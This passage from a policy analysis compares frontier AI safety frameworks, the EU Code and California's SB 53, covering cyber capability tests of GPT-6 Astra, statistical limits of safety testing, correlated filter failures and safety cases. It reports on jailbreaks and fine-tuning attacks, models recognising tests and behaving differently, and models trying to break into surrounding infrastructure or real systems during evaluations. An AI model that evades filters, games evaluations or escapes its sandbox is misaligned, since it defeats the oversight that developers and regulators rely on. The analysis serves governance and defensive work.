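| METR's example | It completes, with 50% reliability, machine learning projects that take experts at least eight hours, or more than doubles the speed of researchers' work | Strong weight security; before internal use, a safety case approved by a governance board and an outside organisation |
| Anthropic's policy | It could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation | Ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work, and risk reports with outside review |
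| OpenAI's Critical level | It is a superhuman research scientist, or delivers a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, for several months | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |

METR's threshold is by far the easiest to reach. Anthropic points out that doubling the speed of researchers' work does not double the speed of AI progress, because progress also depends on factors such as computing power.

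Anthropic gives an example of what doubling the speed of progress would mean. If developers in a normal year use three times as much computation and become three times as efficient at using it, the combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years bring a gain of 9 × 9 = 81, so progress has doubled in speed if a single year brings an 81-fold gain. OpenAI's Critical level requires a far larger change, a fivefold increase in speed over 2024.

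Anthropic has already revised this threshold several times. Version 3.0 did not make clear whether it referred to the speed of progress or the productivity of researchers, and version 3.1 settled on the speed of progress. Version 3.4 addressed the case where AI tools make research much faster while other sources of progress decline, so that the overall pace stays the same. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, even though progress would have slowed sharply without AI, because the threshold is meant to catch progress that keeps accelerating. The company admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". A legislature would probably have had the same difficulty, and would have needed a new law for each correction.

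### What the companies have loosened and tightened

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025), Anthropic still promised not to train or release a model capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, weakened that promise. For each threshold, Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not commit to following the recommendations if others don't. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

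Anthropic's plans can differ widely from its recommendations for the industry. One threshold covers models that could help a well-funded team design new chemical or biological weapons. For these models, Anthropic plans protections at least as strong as those it introduced in 2025 for a lesser danger. It recommends that the industry meet a higher standard, making even well-resourced attackers unlikely to steal the model or reliably bypass its safeguards.

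In other respects the policy has become stricter. Anthropic must now publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks. It publishes safety goals and grades its own progress towards them. About once a year, it will commission an outside check on whether it followed its main procedures. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, must both approve any decision that Anthropic justifies largely by pointing to risks that competitors create anyway.

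Smaller revisions have both expanded and reduced scrutiny of Risk Reports. Version 3.2 let the trust request outside reviews of the reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, narrowed internal access to the full reports from all staff with regular clearance to a group of at least 200.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, welcomes the added transparency but notes that it still depends largely on Anthropic's own reporting. GovAI would rather a company admit its limits than maintain a commitment it will not honour. It also worries that competitors will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. This concern is serious because Anthropic's first policy served as a model for theirs.

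OpenAI published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025. It tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, each with a High and a Critical threshold. A model that crosses the High threshold needs safeguards before release, and one that crosses the Critical threshold also needs them during development.

The revision removed some protections. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. Fortune (2025) also quoted a new clause under which OpenAI "may adjust our requirements" if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI moved a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown into "research categories", which have no High or Critical thresholds.

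Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework made AI self-improvement a category of its own. It also requires safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model that pursues goals its developer did not intend, before OpenAI uses a model with High cyber capabilities internally at large scale. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, calls the attention to internal use a clear improvement, but objects that the sections on safeguards mostly leave out how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

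OpenAI is now replacing version 2 of its framework. In August 2026 it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* records that the company confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached that level. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI was by then preparing another version and considered the original framework, written mostly in 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously.

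Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction from OpenAI on manipulation. Version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, dated 22 September 2025, added a threshold for models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. It also extended safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly accelerate AI research.

### Separate documents for the law

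Anthropic and OpenAI now each keep a voluntary policy and a separate document for regulators. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before SB 53 took effect and describes the Responsible Scaling Policy as its voluntary statement of best practice. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026 and still uses the Preparedness Framework for its own decisions.

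There are practical reasons for this. The companies' own policies concern disasters far larger than those the statute covers. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is about harms that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and Anthropic's policy is about threats to human existence or to the stability of the world. The law also covers subjects that a company's own policy may leave out. For example, Anthropic's voluntary policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, but its compliance framework covers them.

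The separation also affects which promises the law can enforce. OpenAI's two documents define the most dangerous level of cyber capability in almost the same words. Under the Preparedness Framework, if a model reaches that level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The Frontier Governance Framework, which is OpenAI's official framework under SB 53, commits the company only to withholding a model from release if the remaining risk exceeds an acceptable level.

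A California prosecutor might still try to enforce the voluntary documents. SB 53 defines a frontier AI framework by its contents, as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risk, and both voluntary policies seem to fit. OpenAI's governance framework also refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of how the company makes release decisions, which might bring at least that appendix within the law. The companies would answer that they have publicly stated which document is the official one. It would be better for the legislature to settle the question than for a court to do so after an accident.

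### Grades for the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the study of twelve developers cited earlier, is the most detailed grading of the published frameworks. It scored them against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries, covering how developers identify, analyse, treat and govern risk. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would still score only 52%. Almost none of the developers stated in numbers how much risk they would tolerate.

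Low scores on such a scale partly reflect how young the field is. An airline regulator can set a tolerable accident rate because it has a long record of flights and crashes, while a number for the risk of an AI-assisted pandemic would be mostly guesswork. However, the criteria also cover ordinary practices such as internal audit, and low scores on these are harder to excuse because a company can introduce them without any scientific advance.

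The study graded documents, so it could not show whether a company did more or less than it had written down. A developer can raise its score by writing a fuller framework without changing anything else, or lose marks by keeping sensitive security measures out of a public text.

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) is one of a set of sheets that cover eight companies and compare their frameworks with the wording of the Code. It lists a framework for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none for the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, had promised in Seoul to publish one.

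Both exercises date from late 2025, so neither covers Anthropic's rewritten policy or OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. Anthropic's new version might gain marks for its regular reports and outside reviews and lose some for its weaker commitments. These changes would offset each other in a single total, so the scores for individual criteria are worth reading.

### The company as author of its own rules

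The main objection to this approach is that a company writes the rule it is held to. It can choose a threshold that its models will not reach soon, or move the threshold when they get close.

Anthropic's record shows how this can happen without bad faith. In 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found that it had completed one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. The next version of the policy allowed six months. Some tests had also failed to show, as the policy required, that a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from danger. The next version dropped the sixfold figure. In May 2025, the month it began applying its stricter security standard, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers the standard had to stop.

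Anthropic gave a reason each time, saying that rushing tests made them worse, that nobody could predict the buffer reliably, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to the risk the standard addressed. These reasons are plausible, and the first two are fairly convincing. But Anthropic had to persuade only its own leadership and board, whereas a regulated company that finds a rule impractical normally has to persuade someone outside the company to change it.

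The usual reply is that fixed rules would soon be out of date, and recent events support it. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, could not yet pose severe risks in areas like biology or cybersecurity. Less than seventeen months later, it placed Astra above its highest cyber threshold. A statute with detailed tests from early 2025 would have been badly out of date by then. But OpenAI's own framework was also out of date, which suggests that companies may not revise their rules in time even when they are free to do so.

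Defenders of the approach also argue that SB 53 makes a published promise enforceable, which the pledges of 2023 and 2024 were not. Critics already accuse OpenAI of departing from its framework. But enforceability also gives companies a reason to promise less, since they might break any specific commitment they make. OpenAI's legal department oversees updates to the Frontier Governance Framework, and a careful lawyer would prefer a promise of "appropriate" safeguards to a list of specific ones.

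The Code only partly solves this problem. The AI Office can read the full framework and object to it, so a vague one is harder to defend under the Code than under California law. But the company still proposes the level of risk that everyone else must bear.

Regulators could set that level themselves and leave the choice of tests and safeguards to the developers. Anthropic partly supports this position in its own policy. It argues that it would probably be best for third parties to govern all frontier developers and decide which of the developers' safety arguments are good enough.

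## Testing a model against the risk thresholds

Under both the EU Code and the American state laws, developers are mainly responsible for finding out whether their models have crossed the risk thresholds. The Code gives detailed instructions for doing this, while SB 53 leaves the method almost entirely to the developer.

### What the Code and SB 53 require

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake et al., 2025) treats finding risks and measuring them as separate tasks. Under Commitment 2, a signatory lists the risks its model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It draws on what it knows about the model and similar ones, including past incidents and near misses. The list always includes the four risks that the Code names. The signatory then writes scenarios describing how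 each risk could lead to harm.

Under Commitment 3, the signatory analyzes each risk. It collects evidence that doesn't depend on the model, such as incident records, forecasts and interviews with experts. It also tests the model, works out how the model's abilities could lead to harm, and estimates how likely and how severe that harm would be. The estimate can be a label such as "moderate" or "critical" instead of a number. After release, the signatory keeps gathering information about the model's abilities and effects.

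An appendix to the Code sets the standard for tests in the full assessment, which a signatory must complete before putting the model on the EU market. The results must be accurate within the test, a reasonable guide to the model's behavior outside it, and reproducible by others. Testers need relevant expertise, such as a doctorate or three years' work in the field. They also need enough computing power, enough time, and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Under the Code, 20 business days is appropriate in most cases. Part of the testing must be open-ended, because fixed questions find only the problems their designers thought of. In most cases the signatory must also bring in independent evaluators.

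SB 53's testing requirements are much looser than the Code's. A large developer must describe in its framework how it assesses whether a model has reached a threshold, and then follow that description. The act sets no minimum time for testing, no qualifications for testers and no standard of rigour. A company whose framework promised only a few hours of multiple-choice questions could arguably comply, although it would have to publish that plan. In practice, a developer that has signed the Code and sells the same model in Europe and California has to meet the Code's stricter standard.

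### From a test result to a classification

Developers, not regulators, assign models to these capability levels, and a developer's duties under SB 53 and the Code depend on the result. OpenAI's rating of GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, shows the steps involved.

The company begins by choosing a threat and describing the level of ability that would make it serious. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that the model can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems, and write working exploits for them, without human help. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw, and a hardened system is one whose owner has strengthened its defences. The second is that the model, given only a general goal, can devise a new strategy for attacking hardened targets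 and carry it out from start to finish.

Evaluators next build tasks that stand in for the threat, because testing a model on a working power grid would be irresponsible. OpenAI used ExploitBench, a benchmark in which the model writes exploits for publicly known flaws. It also built a newer version from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Experts also directed the model at a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

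Testers then have to draw out everything the model can do, a process called elicitation. They give the model suitable tools, let it work for a long time, improve its instructions and sometimes train it further. Under the Code, they must at least match the skill of the people who might misuse the model and the tools that customers are likely to connect to it. OpenAI's published results come from a version of Astra with the access that vetted defenders get, because the default version would have shown less capability.

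Comparing the results with the threshold takes judgement. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but neither condition includes a score. The security company Irregular also tested Astra for OpenAI, using a suite of 226 challenges built on real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of them (38%), while the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). This is a large increase, but OpenAI's framework doesn't set a percentage at which a model becomes Critical.

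The expert-led tests came closer to what the threshold describes. According to OpenAI, Astra found previously unknown flaws in the browser and the operating system and combined them into working attacks. But one browser and one operating system may not count as "many" systems, and OpenAI based its conclusion on all the evidence together.

The last step is to allow a safety margin by acting before the results are certain. On 7 August, after a few days of preliminary results, OpenAI could not yet rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It tightened its security controls and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them. The final rating came 25 days later. If the early results had been misleading, the pause would have delayed some projects by a few weeks, but waiting for certainty would have meant developing a Critical model under controls designed for a weaker one.

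The Code also requires an estimate of the resulting risk, which a capability test alone cannot provide. Suppose criminals attack hospital networks 100 times a year and succeed once. If a model raised their success rate from 1% to 5%, five attacks a year would succeed. Testing can help estimate the 5%, but the number of attacks has to come from incident records and expert judgement. That number would probably rise too, because easier attacks attract more attackers.

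### The UK's hardest cyber range

The best outside evidence on OpenAI's rating comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where people or models can practise attacks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder ranges. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, gives the results for the hardest one.

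Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI and the security firm SpecterOps spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Earlier ranges contained a weak path for the model to find, but AISI planted none in this one.

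Each model started with a connection to the network and no login for the company's systems. Its goal was to gain administrative control of the Windows machines in the research division, which AISI had separated from the corporate and management systems. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the models received only this objective. They designed experiments to test hypotheses about the defences, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges.

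| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). One of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

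AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results measure what the models can do rather than what an ordinary customer could get from them. This is the right way to test a capability threshold, because a company uses the rating to decide how strong its safeguards must be and can't assume those safeguards in the test.

Zorz lists several other conditions, acknowledged by AISI, that made the attack easier than on a well-run network. The range had automated protection on its machines but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion. AISI had turned off one group of Windows protections because it did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines.

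The network was also small and ran entirely on the company's own premises, with no real users and no old, neglected systems. Most organisations now rely on cloud services, so a model that succeeds here would not necessarily succeed against a typical company. A real network might be harder to attack because someone is watching it, or easier because employees make mistakes. AISI adds that human guidance, a bigger budget or better supporting software could improve the models' results.

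AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's view that both models meet the Critical threshold. The results fit the second of OpenAI's conditions fairly well, because the models were given only a goal and found their own way to it through a hardened network. However, the router mistake let the models skip part of the attack, so they did not have to do everything "end-to-end", and the network was somewhat less hardened than AISI intended. The range has little bearing on the first condition, which concerns many real-world systems, but a model has to meet only one of the two.

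OpenAI had rated GPT-6 Astra Critical three months before AISI published, so the rating did not depend on this test. AISI reached the same conclusion with a different method. Such agreement would be even more useful for a model that its developer had rated below a threshold, because a company has much to gain by understating its model's danger and little to gain, apart from publicity, by exaggerating it.

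### How much a clean result shows

A few successful trials can establish that a model has a dangerous ability. Developers often need to show that a model almost never does something, such as help with an attack or exceed its permissions, and that takes far more trials.

Suppose that each trial has the same unknown probability *p* of failure and that the trials are independent. The probability that *n* trials all pass is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a perfect record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

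(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | About 3% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | About 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

A developer therefore needs about 30,000 trials without a failure to support a claim that a model fails less than once in 10,000 uses. That is feasible for short questions that a computer can mark, but expensive for long tasks. At the median time and cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy, 30,000 runs would cost about $5 million and take 53 years of running time, though many could run at once. A single failure raises the requirement to about 47,000 trials. If the developer changes the model to fix the failure, the count strictly speaking starts again,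 because the result is a new model.

Even a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 may be too high, because a service that handles a million requests a day would produce about 100 failures a day.

The same equation applies to small capability tests, where a dozen runs can establish that a model is dangerous much more easily than that it is safe. A model that fails all 12 attempts at an attack could still have a success rate as high as 22% per attempt (the exact figure, since 3/*n* is less accurate for small *n*). An attacker who makes ten attempts would then have a better than 90% chance of succeeding at least once. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which succeeded in all 12 attempts, the corresponding lower bound on the success rate is 78%.

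These calculations assume that the trials resemble real use, but they differ in several ways. Many trials are near-copies of one another. If a developer runs 300 different prompts 100 times each, it has 30,000 results, but for predicting how the model will respond to new prompts, they count as closer to 300 trials. The bound is then about 1% instead of 0.01%.

Attackers also choose their requests, while a test draws them from a fixed set. Someone who gets 10,000 independent attempts at a safeguard that fails once in 10,000 has a 63% chance of getting through. A skilled attacker does better, because each refusal contains clues about what to try next. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one test that allows for this. The attacker adapts over several turns, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of the allowed attempts.

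Tests can also overstate how often a model fails. OpenAI builds some of its safety tests from conversations that earlier models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. These rates are probably higher than the average user would see, but they may still be lower than a determined attacker could achieve.

OpenAI gave Astra very hard security tasks and watched whether it would try to break into the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving them. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to break in in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Six days after publishing the system card, however, OpenAI added a warning that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

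### How tests go wrong

Most mistakes in capability testing make a model look weaker than it is. A developer that underestimates its model may release it with too few safeguards, and no one will be able to tell from the test results.

Weak elicitation is a common reason that tests understate what a model can do. The time limit alone can determine the result. If AISI had stopped every run on the Zero Energy range after 15 hours, GPT-6.2 Astra would have solved it only about half the time. With a limit of 40 hours, GPT-6 Astra would have failed at least half its runs. Software bugs also lower scores, as do refusals, because a model that declines a task scores the same as one that cannot do it. The Code requires enough engineering support to find and fix both problems. SB 53 requires this only if the developer has committed to it in its own framework.

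Models also sometimes recognise a test and behave differently in it, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how they will behave in real use.

When the best models score close to full marks on a test, it is saturated and can no longer be used to compare them. OpenAI explains in the system card that it dropped two older tests of resistance to malicious instructions for this reason. Its 100% on ExploitBench was also at risk of contamination, because the flaws used in the benchmark were public and Astra might have seen solutions during training. The newer set of flaws reduced that risk.

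Replacing a test takes longer than saturating it. AISI took five months to build the Zero Energy range, and the first Astra models to attempt it solved it in every completed run. Constantin reports that AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." Until AISI has a harder range, it can confirm that a new model is capable enough to solve Zero Energy but cannot easily measure how much more capable it is.

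Saturation is a problem under the Code because a signatory must have at least one measurable tier for cyberattacks that its model has not reached. OpenAI's governance framework, as published in May, has no cyber tier above the one Astra has now passed, so OpenAI appears to need a higher tier and tests that can detect when a model reaches it.

The second problem is with how the Code reduces some duties, including outside evaluation, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier model whose risk was acceptable. One condition is that the new model scores no higher than the old one on a set of quick benchmarks. This is sensible for a minor update, but if the old model already had full marks, every later model will meet the condition, however much more capable it is. Protection then depends on the Code's other requirements, that the benchmarks are state-of-the-art and that there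 is no other reason to think the risk has grown materially.

Time is the remaining constraint. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published its assessment of the successor 75 days later, on 17 November. The Code's 20 business days for an evaluation would take up more than a third of that interval. According to Constantin, AISI's runs with GPT-6.2 Astra took place over four days, 10–13 November, just before the release. But a dozen runs of median length use nearly 900 million tokens, and someone then has to work out what the model did and whether a flaw in the test helped it.

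Outside testers may also be unavailable when a developer is ready to release. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after an incident during its testing. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI could not resume most of its testing until around 1 October. By then, GPT-6 Astra had been on the market for four weeks.

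## Choosing safeguards and showing that they suffice

When a model has crossed a risk threshold, or its developer cannot rule that out, the developer has to choose safeguards and then show that they reduce the risk enough. The EU Code sets a loose standard for those safeguards. SB 53 requires large developers to describe what they do and lets them set the standard.

### Commitment 5 and the Californian rule

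Under Commitment 5 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, signatories promise to apply "appropriate" safety mitigations throughout a model's life. These mitigations must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaking or fine-tuning attacks. Jailbreaking means wording a request so that the model answers it when it would normally refuse. In a fine-tuning attack, someone trains the model further until it stops refusing.

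The Code lists eight kinds of mitigation as examples, and signatories may choose others. Some are routine, such as cleaning the training data, filtering inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse, and opening access in stages. At least one, techniques that give "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees", is still a research goal for today's language models. The list omits limits on an agent's permissions, although an appendix names access to tools and the level of human oversight as possible sources of risk.

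The Code's glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for the purpose, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. A recital adds that signatories will often need at least the state of the art. This gives the AI Office grounds to object if a company's filters are clearly worse than its competitors', but it doesn't specify how many attacks a filter must withstand. Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* also repeats the Code's warning that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act.

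Safeguards must also suit the way the developer releases the model. If anyone can download the weights, the developer can no longer rely on filters, account checks or monitoring, only on safeguards trained into the model. One such safeguard is "unlearning", or training a model to forget a dangerous subject. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined public models that had undergone unlearning for cybersecurity. Most of the methods appeared to hide the hazardous knowledge instead of removing it. A developer that plans to publish weights will therefore find Commitment 5 much harder to meet than one that keeps the model on its own servers.

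SB 53, as AGORA reproduces it, does not name any specific safeguard or set a minimum strength for the mitigations a company describes. It includes a finding that collective safety depends partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the risk, but a legislative finding creates no duty. As with testing, a company could arguably comply by doing very little, such as using one weak filter, as long as it described the filter truthfully and used it as promised.

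The act is stricter about what companies say. It bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, so a company that publishes a figure for how well its safeguards work needs a sound basis for it.

### Matching safeguards to duties

The table translates the general duty to reduce risk into five narrower ones and pairs each with a safeguard that could meet it.

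| Duty | Safeguard | What it stops | What it misses | Evidence a regulator could ask for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the model decline harmful tasks | Safety training | Most plain requests for dangerous help; some misbehaviour by agents | Jailbreaks, fine-tuning attacks, situations unlike those in training | Results on tests that the developer kept out of training |
| Block harmful requests and answers | Input and output filters | Recognisable requests, including some the model would have answered | Coded wording, tasks split into harmless-looking parts | Share of harmful requests that pass every filter; share of harmless ones blocked |
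| Keep dangerous abilities from the wrong people | Account checks and tiered access | Anonymous users, customers the company has banned | Stolen accounts, false identities, approved users who abuse their access | Approval criteria; results when testers apply under false identities |
| Notice misuse or misbehaviour in time | Monitoring | Suspicious patterns across many requests, unauthorised actions by agents | Plans the model does not write down; harm that occurs before anyone reads the alert | Share of planted violations caught; time from alert to response |
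| Limit the damage an agent can do | Restricted permissions, such as no internet access or a spending limit | Whole classes of action, however the model behaves | Mistakes in the settings; harm within the permitted actions | The settings in use; results of attempts to get round them |

Tiered access lets a developer sell one model with different safeguards to different customers. *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a personal blog post by Heloir Yan, describes how Anthropic does this. Fable 5, the public version, has all the safeguards, Mythos 5 lacks only the cyber safeguards, and a biology programme lifts only the biology safeguards. According to the post, Anthropic's benchmark results come from a version without safeguards that nobody outside the company can buy. Regulators therefore need to know which version each piece of evidence comes from, because tests of a version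 without safeguards cannot show how well the safeguards protect the public.

Filters can also use the results of account checks. Anthropic says it is adjusting the safeguards for its Opus 5 models to use "a range of account trust signals", so that they block fewer legitimate requests. This is sensible, because the same question about a software flaw can come from a hospital's security team or from a criminal. However, relying on these signals also makes a trusted account more valuable to steal.

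Monitoring is the hardest safeguard to judge from documents alone. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood, so a regulator learns very little from a company's statement that it monitors its agents. Planting violations and counting how many the monitors catch gives a much better idea of how well the monitoring works.

Permission limits are easier to inspect, though they can fail for mundane reasons. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes three cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems to a mistake in an outside firm's test environment, which gave the models internet access. In the tests that led to AISI's own incident, AISI had deliberately granted internet access to give its agents the tools a real attacker would have. It has since tightened that access and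 begun monitoring evaluations as they run. In both organizations' tests, the models were running without their usual cyber safeguards, so the permissions mattered more than they would for an ordinary customer.

### Filters that fail together

Developers usually combine safeguards in the hope that one will catch what another misses. Suppose a service passes every request through three filters, and each filter misses 10% of harmful requests. If the failures are independent, the share that gets past all three is:

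0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

Out of a million harmful requests, 1,000 get through.

Now suppose that 2% of harmful requests defeat all three filters for a shared reason, such as a code that appeared in none of the filters' training data. Each filter still misses 10% overall, so it misses 8 of the other 98 in every hundred, or about 8.2% of them. If those remaining failures are independent, the total is:

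0.02 + 0.98 × 0.082³ ≈ 0.0205, or about 2%

About 20,500 requests in a million now get through, roughly twenty times as many. Testing each filter separately would show the same 10% miss rate in both cases.

The shared weakness also determines which improvements are worth paying for.

| Change to the three filters with a 2% shared weakness | Harmful requests that get through |
|---|---|
| None | 2.05% |
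| Add a fourth filter with the same weakness | 2.00% |
| Halve each filter's overall miss rate to 5%, leaving the shared weakness | 2.00% |
| Halve the shared weakness to 1%, leaving each overall miss rate at 10% | 1.07% |

Adding another similar filter achieves almost nothing, but a different kind of safeguard can do much more. An account check, for example, does not examine the request, so a new code has no effect on it. If it turned away half of the people with harmful aims, however they worded their requests, it would roughly halve the number who get through.

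Filters are likely to share weaknesses because developers often build them from similar examples. Attackers also look for these shared weaknesses. Once someone finds a wording that passes every filter, others can copy it, and the 2% may grow quickly.

A developer can test whether the filters fail independently by sending the same 10,000 harmful requests to each one separately and counting those that all three miss. That count would be about 10 if the failures were independent and about 205 with the shared weakness. A company that multiplied the three miss rates and published a figure of 0.1% without running this test would be making a claim it had not checked. If the test had shown the shared weakness and the company published 0.1% anyway, it would struggle to defend the figure as reasonable under SB 53.

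Adding layers of filters also increases false alarms. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful and each of three filters wrongly flags a different 0.5% of harmless requests. Among a million requests, the filters catch about 98 of the 100 harmful ones but also flag about 15,000 harmless ones. More than 99% of the flagged requests are harmless, so the developer is under pressure to loosen the filters.

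### What happened with Claude Fable 5

Anthropic tried to ease this pressure by giving many flagged users a weaker answer instead of none. According to its help page, classifiers (programs trained to sort text into categories) check every request to the Fable models. If a request seems to involve offensive hacking techniques, for example, the service visibly passes it to a less capable Opus model. It blocks some other requests, including attempts to extract the model's reasoning. Anthropic acknowledges that the checks also catch harmless requests and says it is working to make them more precise.

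When flagged requests go to a weaker model, a false alarm inconveniences the user less, so the developer can set the classifier to flag more requests. The weaker model must itself be safe enough to answer them, and the classifier must catch the harmful ones. Any harmful request it misses goes to the stronger model, which then has only its own training to make it refuse.

The arrangement also hindered outside testing. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or routed them to Claude Opus 4.8. Some testers also held back their private prompts because Anthropic required all users to let it keep prompts and outputs for 30 days. The Code partly addresses this by requiring signatories to give enough independent evaluators free access to the version with the fewest safeguards. Outsiders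 testing the public version still have to work out which model answered them.

Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had included a hidden safeguard in Fable 5 that limited the model's use for AI research, and that it abandoned the policy after an outcry that began within hours of the release. Hiding a safeguard makes it harder for attackers to get around, but honest users then get worse results without knowing why, and outside testers may mistake a restriction for a lack of ability. A developer could avoid most of these problems by disclosing that a restriction exists and keeping only the details of how it works confidential.

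### How a safety case works

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. British law has required offshore oil and gas operators to produce safety cases since the 1990s, following the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988, which killed 167 people. The burden of proof is on the operator rather than the inspector.

The Code requires something close to this. Before putting a model on the market, a signatory must give the AI Office a detailed justification for considering the risks acceptable, including the safety margins it used. It must describe every safety mitigation and its limitations, compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers draw out the model's full abilities, and state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. METR reads the Code as also requiring the company's framework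 to explain how the company will choose its mitigations. SB 53 requires summaries of assessments and their results, but not an argument that connects them to a conclusion.

The simplest safety case is that the model cannot do the harmful thing. OpenAI can no longer make that case for GPT-6 Astra when the harm is hacking, so its argument has to rest on safeguards.

The earlier example of hospital networks, which uses invented numbers, shows how such an argument works. Criminals make 100 attacks a year, and a model would raise their success rate from 1% to 5%.

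1. **State the claim.** Offering this version of the model through the company's own service will cause no more than 0.2 extra successful attacks a year, or one every five years.
2. **Estimate the risk without safeguards.** If every attacker had the model's full help, there would be four extra successes a year. To get from 4 to 0.2, the safeguards must deny useful help to at least 95% of attackers.
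3. **Split the claim into parts that together imply it.** Attackers cannot get the model except through the service, which depends on the security of the weights. No more than 2.5% of attackers get useful help from the service, half the permitted 5%, to leave a margin. The number of attacks stays at about 100.
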